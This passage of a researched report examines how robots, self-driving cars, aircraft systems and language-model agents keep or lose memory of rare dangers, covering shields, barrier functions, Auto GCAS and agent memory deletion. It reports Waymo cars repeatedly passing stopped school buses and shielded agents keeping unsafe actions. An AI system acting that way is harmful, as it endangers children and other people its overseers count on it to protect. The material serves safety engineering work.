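| Ju and colleagues | A failure within the next few steps | No, stored as safe | No, stored as safe |
| Dong and Guo | A sequence that ends in a "collision" | Yes, if it stops inside a junction | Yes, if it stops inside a junction |
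| Fernandes and colleagues | An image the network finds unfamiliar | Probably | Probably |
| Gros and colleagues | A poor value estimate or a novel state | Probably | Probably |

The odd entries for Dong and Guo come from their training rule, which counts a collision whenever a car drops below 0.1 metres per second inside the junction. They chose it because their simulator doesn't register some dangerous conflicts in which cars brake hard and stop. The rule includes near misses that a strict definition would omit, but also cars that stopped for harmless reasons.

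A sensible condition for storing events still needs the right threshold. In another racing experiment, Kompella and colleagues gave the agent a table for driving in the slipstream of the car ahead, which it needed to do to overtake. The simulator rates the slipstream from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, all five runs were winning consistently by round 110, while runs with uniform replay took 70 to 505 rounds to start winning. At 0.1, almost any car ahead triggered the table, and the benefit shrank. At 0.9, the agent had to get very close before anything was stored, and the runs varied more. For a rare danger, setting the threshold too high is the more serious mistake, because the robot may get only one chance to store the event. Kompella and colleagues found that badly chosen events usually did no worse than uniform replay, provided the tables took up no more than about 30% of the total.

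*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues; last row of the table) describes a program that archives states from which the agent can restart in simulation. A state qualifies if the agent's value estimate jumps unexpectedly there, or if a network trained on past states rates it as unfamiliar. To keep the archive at a fixed size, the program either groups similar states and keeps one from each group, or keeps states that are as far apart as possible.

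At regular intervals it also tests the agent from every archived state. It then compares the result with the best one the agent has achieved from similar states:

regret = best past result − current result.

If the robot used to get safely past the parked cars in 95% of simulated attempts and now manages 60%, the regret is 0.35, and the program trains more from that state. This measures forgetting directly and avoids the outdated priorities of prioritised replay. On a racetrack, an agent trained this way reached the finish without crashing 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a plain DQN and 65% for a method that restarts from stored states without these tests. But the program needs a way to return to the stored state, which for a real near miss means rebuilding the scene in a simulator.

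### Separating the store from the rest of the method

The clearest evidence that a separate store keeps a system from forgetting a danger comes from the *Gran Turismo* experiment. The learning algorithm, network, rewards and total buffer size were the same with and without the table, so the table probably caused the difference. The quadruped and junction studies can't support a similar conclusion because both changed several other things along with the buffers. Fernandes and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, which shows what the store contributed, but only for finding rare objects.

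The racing result still combines two effects. The table kept records of excursions after the main buffer had overwritten them, and it also made the agent train on them more often. A larger main buffer would have tested the first effect, and sampling the excursions still in the main buffer more often would have tested the second. If more frequent sampling alone were enough, engineers could do without a separate store as long as the agent kept making mistakes. They would still need one for a near miss that never happens again, because no sampling rule can draw a record that the buffer has deleted.

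## When is a fixed safety rule better than a memory?

A fixed safety rule is better than a memory when engineers can describe a danger in advance and the system can sense it in time to act. A protected store is empty until something has gone wrong, or nearly wrong, while a rule such as "never go too fast to stop" applies from a robot's first trip. Training the robot's network doesn't change the rule, so it works just as well after 100,000 uneventful trips.

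A fixed rule covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Serve's robots got their rule about bus shelters only after one robot hit a shelter, although the others can now follow it without having experienced or rehearsed the crash.

Engineers enforce such rules with a safety filter, which changes or blocks any proposed action that would break a safety condition. A warning in a language-model agent's notes counts as a fixed rule only if a separate program enforces it.

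### Shields

A shield is a safety filter that a computer works out from a formal specification, a precise statement of what must never happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to use as little energy as possible within those limits.

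To build the shield, a program combines the specification with a rough model of the tank and treats the result as a game with 602 states. The agent's opponent is the environment, which can set any flow rates the model allows. The program finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to one of those states. For example, it blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate could bring the level to 100. The program calculates this limit from the model, so the agent doesn't have to cause a flood to learn it.

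In a driving task, a simulated car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded DQN was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent never broke this rule and scored about as well as it did without the shield. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues had not reduced deaths in Seaquest, but the shield had an easier task because it read the oxygen level directly from the simulator and its rules did not cover collisions.

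### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits quantities that vary continuously, such as acceleration. It is based on the idea that a system can be unable to avoid a crash before anything has gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but can't stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only states from which the system can still avoid a crash.

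Suppose the delivery robot is moving at speed v towards a child standing at distance d, and its strongest braking is b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it is in the safe set as long as

h = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

The filter keeps it there by limiting how fast this margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ sets how early the filter starts to intervene. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so in theory it never falls below zero. For the robot, the condition becomes a limit on its acceleration a:

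a ≤ b(κh/v − 1).

The table shows what this means for a speed of 1.5 m/s, maximum braking of 2 m/s², and κ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the child | Margin h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.44 m | Accelerate by at most 1.25 m/s² |
| 2 m | 1.44 m | Brake by at least 0.08 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.44 m | Brake by at least 1.42 m/s² |
| 0.56 m | 0 m | Brake as hard as possible |

If the action that the policy proposes meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does.

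If a child steps out only 40 centimetres ahead, the margin is already negative and no filter can help. To guard against that, the robot would have to pass parked cars at 1.26 metres per second or less, even if it reacted instantly. This speed limit would add about 12 seconds for every 100 metres of parked cars on every trip, but no robot would have to encounter a child stepping out before the limit applied.

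The safe set is easy to calculate for a robot moving in a straight line. Hobbs and colleagues warn that, for complex machines, the calculation may be impractical or produce a safe set much smaller than necessary. Ju and colleagues avoid this calculation by learning the boundary from recorded falls, but a learned boundary can be wrong or drift like any other network output.

### A simple backup controller

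Runtime assurance systems check a controller's commands while it is running. In one common form, the Simplex architecture, a complex main controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller when danger is close.

On a delivery robot, the main controller could be a neural network and the backup a program that only brakes. Before each action, a monitor simulates the robot taking it and then braking hard. If the robot would stop without hitting anyone, it takes the action. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately, which should work because the previous check covered braking from this position. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might fly in a safe circle instead.

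Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they don't have to verify them again when they change the main controller, which is useful for a system that keeps learning. Even if the network forgets everything it learned about children, the backup still brakes. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should have some confidence in the main controller rather than rely on the backup alone.

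### A safe following distance in numbers

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe from very rare accidents. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is 1,000 times safer, a company would have to drive it roughly 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to its planning software.

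They therefore wrote rules meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, provided that certain assumptions hold. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_accel until it reacts and then brakes at only a_min, while the front car brakes at a_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

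Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The reaction time is 0.5 seconds, a_accel is 2 m/s², a_min is 5 m/s² and a_max is 8 m/s². The distance is then

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

These values are examples, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the actual ones. The next table shows what happens if the rear car keeps this distance but one assumption is wrong.

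| What is really true | Distance needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 29 m | None |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 34 m | 5 m |
| The front car is moving at 18 m/s, not 20 | 34 m | 5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 4 m/s², not 5 | 40 m | 11 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to react, not 0.5 | 44 m | 15 m |
| The front car stops dead | 54 m | 25 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and all other conditions are at their worst, the rear car hits it at about 25 km/h. But if the rear car holds its speed before braking, instead of accelerating, the gap between the cars is only 65 centimetres too short. A pessimistic assumption about one number can therefore offset an optimistic assumption about another.

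Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car never hits the car in front if it keeps the minimum distance and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to confirm that such collisions don't happen. Both proofs apply only to cars that behave as the model assumes.

### Pulling out of a dive

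Fighter aircraft already use runtime assurance to prevent a rare and usually fatal event, collision with the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

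Auto GCAS compares the path of a possible recovery with a digital terrain map, and takes over at the last moment when that path would come too close to the ground. On the F-16 it uses only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. Engineers could therefore practise the rare event as often as they liked. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights before the system entered service.

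Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which the company helped develop, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the total may be higher now.

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory, a developer of Auto GCAS, claims that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, or nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The number of saves can't confirm the 98% figure without a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

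The designers worried at least as much about false alarms. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. At 400 knots, that is about 300 metres of flight. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

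Auto GCAS is also designed not to act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS would not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed.

Taiwan had sought the system after a fatal crash in 2018, but its older F-16s had analogue flight controls that needed a new interface. Two more of its F-16 pilots died in 2020 and 2022 after losing consciousness. The air force remembered the danger and the rule already existed, but the aircraft couldn't yet carry it out.

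More aircraft are getting the system. The US Navy is set to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) to keep them from hitting each other. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that answer its signals, and directs pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks imminent. Engineers wrote its logic by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, a computer uses a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to calculate the best advice for each situation in advance, then stores the results in tables. Neither system learns in flight, so years without a close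 encounter don't change its advice.

### When rules conflict

Two sensible rules can require opposite actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine adding a rule to RSS that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If the car in front then brakes, the driver has to accelerate and brake at the same time. In the single-lane case, they avoid this conflict by having each nearby car set only an upper limit on acceleration, so that obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others.

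Building a shield reveals conflicts before the agent starts. If the program finds that no strategy can satisfy every rule in the model from the starting state, engineers have to change the specification.

These methods can resolve only conflicts between rules that engineers consider together. In July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over southern Germany to descend, while their TCAS issued a command to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS command and also descended, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Under international procedures, pilots must now follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

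### What the system fails to see

A correct rule doesn't help if the system misreads the situation. Starship's robot in Tallinn presumably had a rule about red lights, but according to the company, it misjudged the signals. In the RSS example, overestimating the front car's speed by 2 metres per second leaves the rear car 5 metres too close.

The model behind the rule can be wrong too. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, point out that better probability estimates won't restore a hazard that the model leaves out altogether. A shield's safety guarantee also holds only while events fit the model. If events contradict it, the program that builds the shield counts the game as won, and from then on the shield as Alshiekh and colleagues define it blocks nothing. Engineers would need a separate alarm for that case.

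Auto GCAS monitors the systems that supply its data and doesn't start a recovery if one of them has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Not intervening makes sense when a pilot is on board. A delivery robot with a failed sensor should usually stop, although stopping in the middle of a junction could also be dangerous.

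### Too much caution

Rules that assume the worst can make a system useless. If the RSS formula assumes that the front car can stop instantly, the required gap grows from 29 to 54 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would make normal traffic impossible. Ma and colleagues warn that a car that keeps waiting to be safe may never get through a junction, and may make other drivers less predictable.

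Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could then force a violation of the safety rule. How much freedom this leaves the robot depends on the model. If the model allows for a child running out from behind every parked car at any speed, even the least restrictive shield may keep the robot at the depot.

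Recent work tries to protect progress as well as safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters mainly check for immediate problems such as collisions or leaving the road. Its framework also checks whether a command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead repairs the specification so that a shielded agent can still reach its goals.

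### An agent that is always rescued

An agent that learns behind a perfect filter never experiences the danger, so its replay buffer may never contain a record of it.

Suppose the robot's policy proposes to drive on towards the child and a shield makes it brake. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train the policy on the blocked action. The training program can penalise the action or give it the reward that braking earned. With the second option, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and its best policy may even include them. Penalties don't guarantee that the agent learns to avoid them either. The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* kept attempting moves that were penalised. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

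This matters only if the filter fails. A conscious pilot still knows to avoid the ground when Auto GCAS is unavailable, but a robot that has always relied on its filter might drive straight at the child. Ju and colleagues reduce this dependence by training the policy with the filter on and adding a term that teaches it to need fewer corrections.

A filter could also supply the memory the agent lacks. Each intervention marks an event that might have ended badly, even if nobody was hurt and the reward didn't change. The program could save the preceding steps and the blocked action in a protected store, and train the policy on them as near misses. Ma and colleagues propose a similar memory, not yet tested, that would record what happened in a near miss, how the system recovered and which of its assumptions had failed.

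## How do self-driving vehicles keep hold of situations they almost never meet?

Developers of self-driving cars pool the experience of a whole fleet rather than relying on each car to remember a rare danger. They save the dangerous moments outside the cars' neural networks and can test new software against them before releasing it. Pooling matters because even a large fleet seldom meets the worst events. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this scarcity is a major obstacle to making cars safe through deep learning.

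### How many miles it takes to rule out a danger

Official US figures put the 2023 road death rate at 1.26 per 100 million miles, or roughly one death per 100 million miles for human drivers. If an event has a chance p of happening in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is about e^(−np). That falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A company that drives 3/p miles without the event can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below p.

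The table applies this rule to an imaginary fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day. The first row uses the rate at which self-driving test cars in California disengaged, or handed control back to a person, in 2021. That rate comes from Liu and Feng (2022), a preprint of the article above. The last row is based on their remark that some commentators want self-driving cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers.

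| Rate to rule out | Event-free miles needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 disengagement in 50,000 miles | 150,000 | Half a day |
| 1 death in 100 million miles | 300 million | 2.7 years |
| 1 death in 10 billion miles | 30 billion | 274 years |

A single death along the way raises the required distance from 300 million miles to about 474 million. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out, the count also starts again when the software changes. If it changes every three months, each version covers 27 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is less than about 11 times the human rate.

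### Why so much driving teaches so little

Rarity slows learning as well as testing. Liu and Feng consider a case in which ordinary driving adds only noise to the changes in a network's weights, and this noise averages out to zero. All the useful information then comes from safety-critical events, which make up a share ρ of the records.

They compare two ways of estimating the average. One uses every record, and the other counts the contribution of ordinary records as zero. Both give the right answer on average, but the first is far noisier. If ordinary and critical records contribute amounts of similar size, the variances satisfy

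σ²_all ≥ σ²_critical / ρ.

Suppose one record in a million is critical and contributes 1, while every other record contributes +1 or −1 at random. The true average is one-millionth. A program that uses every record needs about a trillion of them before the noise is as small as that average. A program that ignores the ordinary records needs about a million, the number it takes on average to meet one critical event. This adds to the problem Daley and colleagues described, in which common events shift the weights in their own direction. Even when the common events average out to zero, as they do here, their noise still hides the rare event's contribution.

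The argument assumes that the network has nothing left to learn from ordinary driving, which is true only once it has learned it. It also assumes that the noise is equally large for both kinds of record, which Liu and Feng expect mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Because these assumptions fit different stages of training, the factor of a million is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement.

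They also warn against keeping only crash records. A network meant to reduce crashes also needs records of near misses, because those show which actions prevented a crash. The steps before the danger appeared don't belong among the critical records, since much of the drive before a crash may have been harmless.

### Training on critical moments only

Feng and colleagues applied this idea in a 2023 *Nature* paper to test a self-driving car rather than train one. They trained the simulated traffic around the car to make dangerous moves at the moments most likely to expose a weakness. They then used importance sampling, the correction described earlier for simulated dangers, to estimate from the resulting crashes how often the car would crash in normal traffic.

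*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a version of dense reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 for a crash and 0 for everything else. The value of a state therefore reflects how likely it is to lead to a crash. The program treats a state as critical if its estimated value is above zero, removes all the other states, and joins the critical ones together. It then passes the crash reward back along this shorter chain. If a drive of 1,000 steps ends in a crash and only 12 of the steps were critical, the reward passes back through 12 steps instead of 1,000.

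Feng and colleagues reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speed-up would reduce 300 million test miles to between 3,000 and 300,000. However, they measured crash rates rather than deaths, and the result depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

The method's weak point is how it decides which moments are critical. A child may run out from a gap between parked cars, for example. If the model of traffic contains no hidden children, the program assigns the gap a value of zero and deletes the moments in which the car should have slowed down. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) uses the same kind of deletion for underground car parks. It assumes that the chance of a hazardous scenario stays about the same when the program ignores states that contribute little to it.

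Another risk of training the car itself only on critical moments is that it could forget ordinary driving. Other driving research avoids this by using replay priorities that keep some uneventful records in the training data.

### From one vehicle to the whole fleet

In January 2026, a girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo taxi hit her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The estimate for the human driver comes from a model that Waymo uses and describes as peer-reviewed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into how the car was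 meant to behave near schools, including whether it kept to speed limits.

A fleet can learn from an event like this only if the vehicle uploads its record of it. The imaginary delivery robot produces 1.8 billion records over 100,000 trips, far too many for people to inspect, so a small program on the vehicle, called a trigger, selects what to upload. It detects signs of trouble, such as hard braking or an intervention by the safety filter, and uploads the seconds around them. If the trigger fires once in 100 trips, the developer receives 1,000 clips, one of which shows the child. People can look through 1,000 clips and label that one, so the trigger can still be useful even if the other 999 are false alarms.

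Engineers then rebuild the scene in a simulator, vary the child's speed, the light and the width of the gap, and add the resulting scenes to a scenario library. They can use these scenes to retrain the network and to run regression tests, which check that a new version of the software still does what the old one did. If the new version hits the simulated child, the company holds it back.

Such a test works as a memory outside the network. Later training can't alter the stored scene, and engineers test the software on it once for every release. The network may still forget how to handle the scene, but engineers find out before the software reaches the road. Gros and colleagues' program similarly measured what an agent had lost by testing it from archived states.

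The 3/p rule also applies to these tests. A new version that passes one scene with a child may fail the next. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1% of such scenes, engineers need it to pass about 300 different ones without a failure. That takes little time in a simulator, but the result holds only if the 300 scenes are as varied as those on real streets.

Public collections of rare scenes let outsiders make similar checks. Waymo's WOD-E2E, released in 2025, contains 4,021 clips, about 12 hours of driving, of situations that the company says occur less than 0.03% of the time. People rated possible paths through each scene out of 10, and a program's score depends on how well its path matches the ones they preferred. Poutine, the model that won Waymo's 2025 challenge, scored 7.99. The score measures agreement with human judgement on recorded scenes, not crashes avoided.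 A single score can't show forgetting, but developers could look for it by comparing the scores of successive releases.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals stop. From the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. It is rare, though, for a car to drive past one just as a child steps into the road.

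In its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

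If this account is right, the case comes close to real forgetting. Waymo writes that the behaviour appeared only with that release, which implies that earlier software had stayed put in the same situation. The cause was a change in one part of the system that upset the balance between two sensible rules, not a shortage of school buses in recent experience. Any tests that Waymo ran before the release either left out this situation or failed to catch the change.

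The filing has no figures for how earlier releases behaved. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025, three months before the release, and January 2026. If any of them happened before the release, the August change can't explain those. The Austin school district's transport director described the problem differently, saying that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Stopping briefly and driving on is correct at a stop sign, which a car meets far more often than a school bus, so his description would fit a common lesson displacing a rarer one. Waymo's explanation is more specific, but nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

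Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. After what the company calls successful validation, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

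Separately, media reports prompted the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident, in which a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed close to children getting off a bus, and turned left across the front of the bus.

A test can easily miss a failure this rare. If "thousands" of buses a week means at least 2,000, then 12 citations in about seven weeks is at most about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 100 randomly chosen school-bus scenes would have had about an 8% chance of including a failure. Any violations that went uncited, as the one on 22 September did, would make the true rate higher. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had met, a figure needed to calculate the rate properly.

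### Did the fix hold?

The November update did not end the violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, reports 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the update, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. In one case, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

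At 1.5 violations a week, Austin would go two school weeks without one by chance only about 5% of the time, so it could have confirmed a complete fix quickly. But its count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News (Blad gives 23). If holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the five new violations are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.3 per school week. On these numbers alone, the update may have helped a great deal or not at all.

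Waymo also tried to collect better data. In December the district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo was recording how the buses' lights looked under various conditions. The company maintained that its software had "meaningfully improved" and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the test.

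Human drivers certainly do badly. Cameras on Austin's 519 buses record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But Waymo's cars are a tiny part of the city's traffic, so comparing them with human drivers would require knowing how many buses each group meets.

One violation after the update had a different cause from the one in the recall. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

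The car did stop, but the human assistant then gave it a wrong answer. A regression test of the driving software would miss this failure unless the simulated assistant sometimes gave wrong answers. A safety filter could keep the car still whenever it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says, but the car had asked for help because its software couldn't determine whether the arm was extended.

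On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. This is hard to reconcile with the count in Austin, where 19 violations had occurred by 20 November. Either at least 20 more followed across the country, or the agency is counting a narrower set of incidents.

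Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. At the old rate, it would have received about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since then, so this is good evidence of improvement if Austin's cameras and police worked as before. Any improvement could have come from repairing the software, retraining the remote assistants or keeping the cars away from buses.

Something similar happened with construction zones. According to a recall filing published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo stopped its cars from using some freeways, began to update their software on 16 June 2026, and started to return them to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because several had entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then filed another recall,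 for cars that drive into closed lanes. The company attributes these cases to unusual circumstances, so the new fault may differ from the old one, but the June repair did not cover every situation that resembled the first.

### A memory to consult while driving

A scenario library affects a car only through the next software release. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed a memory of near misses, failures and successful recoveries that the car would consult on the road. Each episode would record the situation, the car's action, how others responded, the outcome, which assumptions failed, how certain the information was, and when and where it came from.

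The car would search this memory for similar interactions rather than similar pictures. A child between parked cars and a cyclist behind a bus look different, but in both cases somebody hidden may be about to cross the car's path. Before a left turn across traffic, the car would work out what it can't see and retrieve near misses with a similar pattern. It would then use them to compare waiting, creeping forward and turning. If it found a relevant failure, it would also simulate more possible futures, in more detail, than for a routine turn. Afterwards it would update the memory with the outcome.

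Old episodes can mislead when sensors, traffic rules or the car's own policy change, so Ma and colleagues want the system to recheck them, give them less weight or forget them. They also keep the memory separate from the safety filter. The memory would inform the choice of action, and the filter would still accept, change or reject that action based on fixed conditions, such as a safe following distance.

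The proposal is a concept that has not been tested in experiments. Nobody has shown that a program can reliably recognise a "comparable interaction", and measuring similarity was already a problem for Isele and Cosgun's coverage rule with images of handwritten digits. Searching also takes time. A search could lead a car to approach a row of parked cars more slowly, but it would be little use once a child had run into the road.

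The school-bus case is harder. The car could store an episode from 12 January in which a remote assistant wrongly said that the bus had no active signals. At the next bus, the car might retrieve that episode and wait even if the assistant again said there were no active signals. But it would have to weigh one wrong answer against perhaps thousands of right ones, and a system that only counted them would trust the assistant again. Giving the wrong answer more weight would sometimes make the car wait behind a parked bus unnecessarily. Ma and colleagues suggest that evaluations count both unsafe decisions to go ahead and unnecessary decisions to wait.

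## Do language-model agents keep rare warnings and standing prohibitions?

Language-model agents already use searchable written memories like the one Ma and colleagues propose for cars, but they do not reliably keep rare warnings in them. They also do not reliably retain a prohibition that a user states once at the start of a long session. In tests, agents retained prohibitions much better when a separate program stored them and added them back to the model's input.

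### How agents choose which notes to delete

Agent memory systems delete notes based on their age, how recently they were used, or their importance. Hu and colleagues give examples of each: MemGPT drops the oldest messages when its working text overflows, MemOS removes the notes that have gone unused the longest, and TiM and MemTool use a language model to judge which notes matter least.

How well an importance score protects a rare warning depends largely on what goes into it. *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a score that combines how recent a note is, how often the agent has used it, and how closely it matches the user's current question. When the memory exceeds its limit, the lowest-scoring notes become candidates for deletion. Suppose a user mentions a penicillin allergy in March, and the memory fills up in June while the user is planning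 a holiday. The note is old, the agent has never used it, and it doesn't match questions about hotels, so it will be among the first deleted.

In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) propose an importance score that also depends partly on how often the system uses a note. They tested it on records from a China Mobile customer-service assistant and report that the system kept more than 70% of the business content they considered high-value, so it may have lost nearly 30% of that content.

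*Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) points out that a system can forget a note by deleting it, by lowering its priority in searches, or by discarding the details and keeping a short summary. A low-priority note stays in storage, and a later question on the same subject may bring it back. Lowering the priority of a rare warning is therefore safer than deleting it, provided the search matches the question to the note.

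### How long an unused warning lasts

Decay with age is one of the usual rules, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, which describes a memory for coding assistants, uses the same curve as MemoryBank, R = e^(−t/S), with t again the time since the system last used the note. It calculates the note's strength as

S = max(S_min, w₁ log(1 + a) + w₂ i + w₃ c + w₄ e).

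Here a is the number of times the system has accessed the note, i is its importance, c is the number of times something has confirmed it, and e is its emotional salience. S_min and the four weights are constants. The system counts a note as forgotten once R falls to 0.05, which happens after

t = S ln 20 ≈ 3.0 S.

The published simulation covers 30 days and measures strength in hours. Low-importance notes that the system accessed only once had a strength of 1.69, so they reached the threshold for forgetting after about five hours. Notes that it accessed every day for a month had a strength of 11.28 and, by the same formula, would count as forgotten after 34 hours without use.

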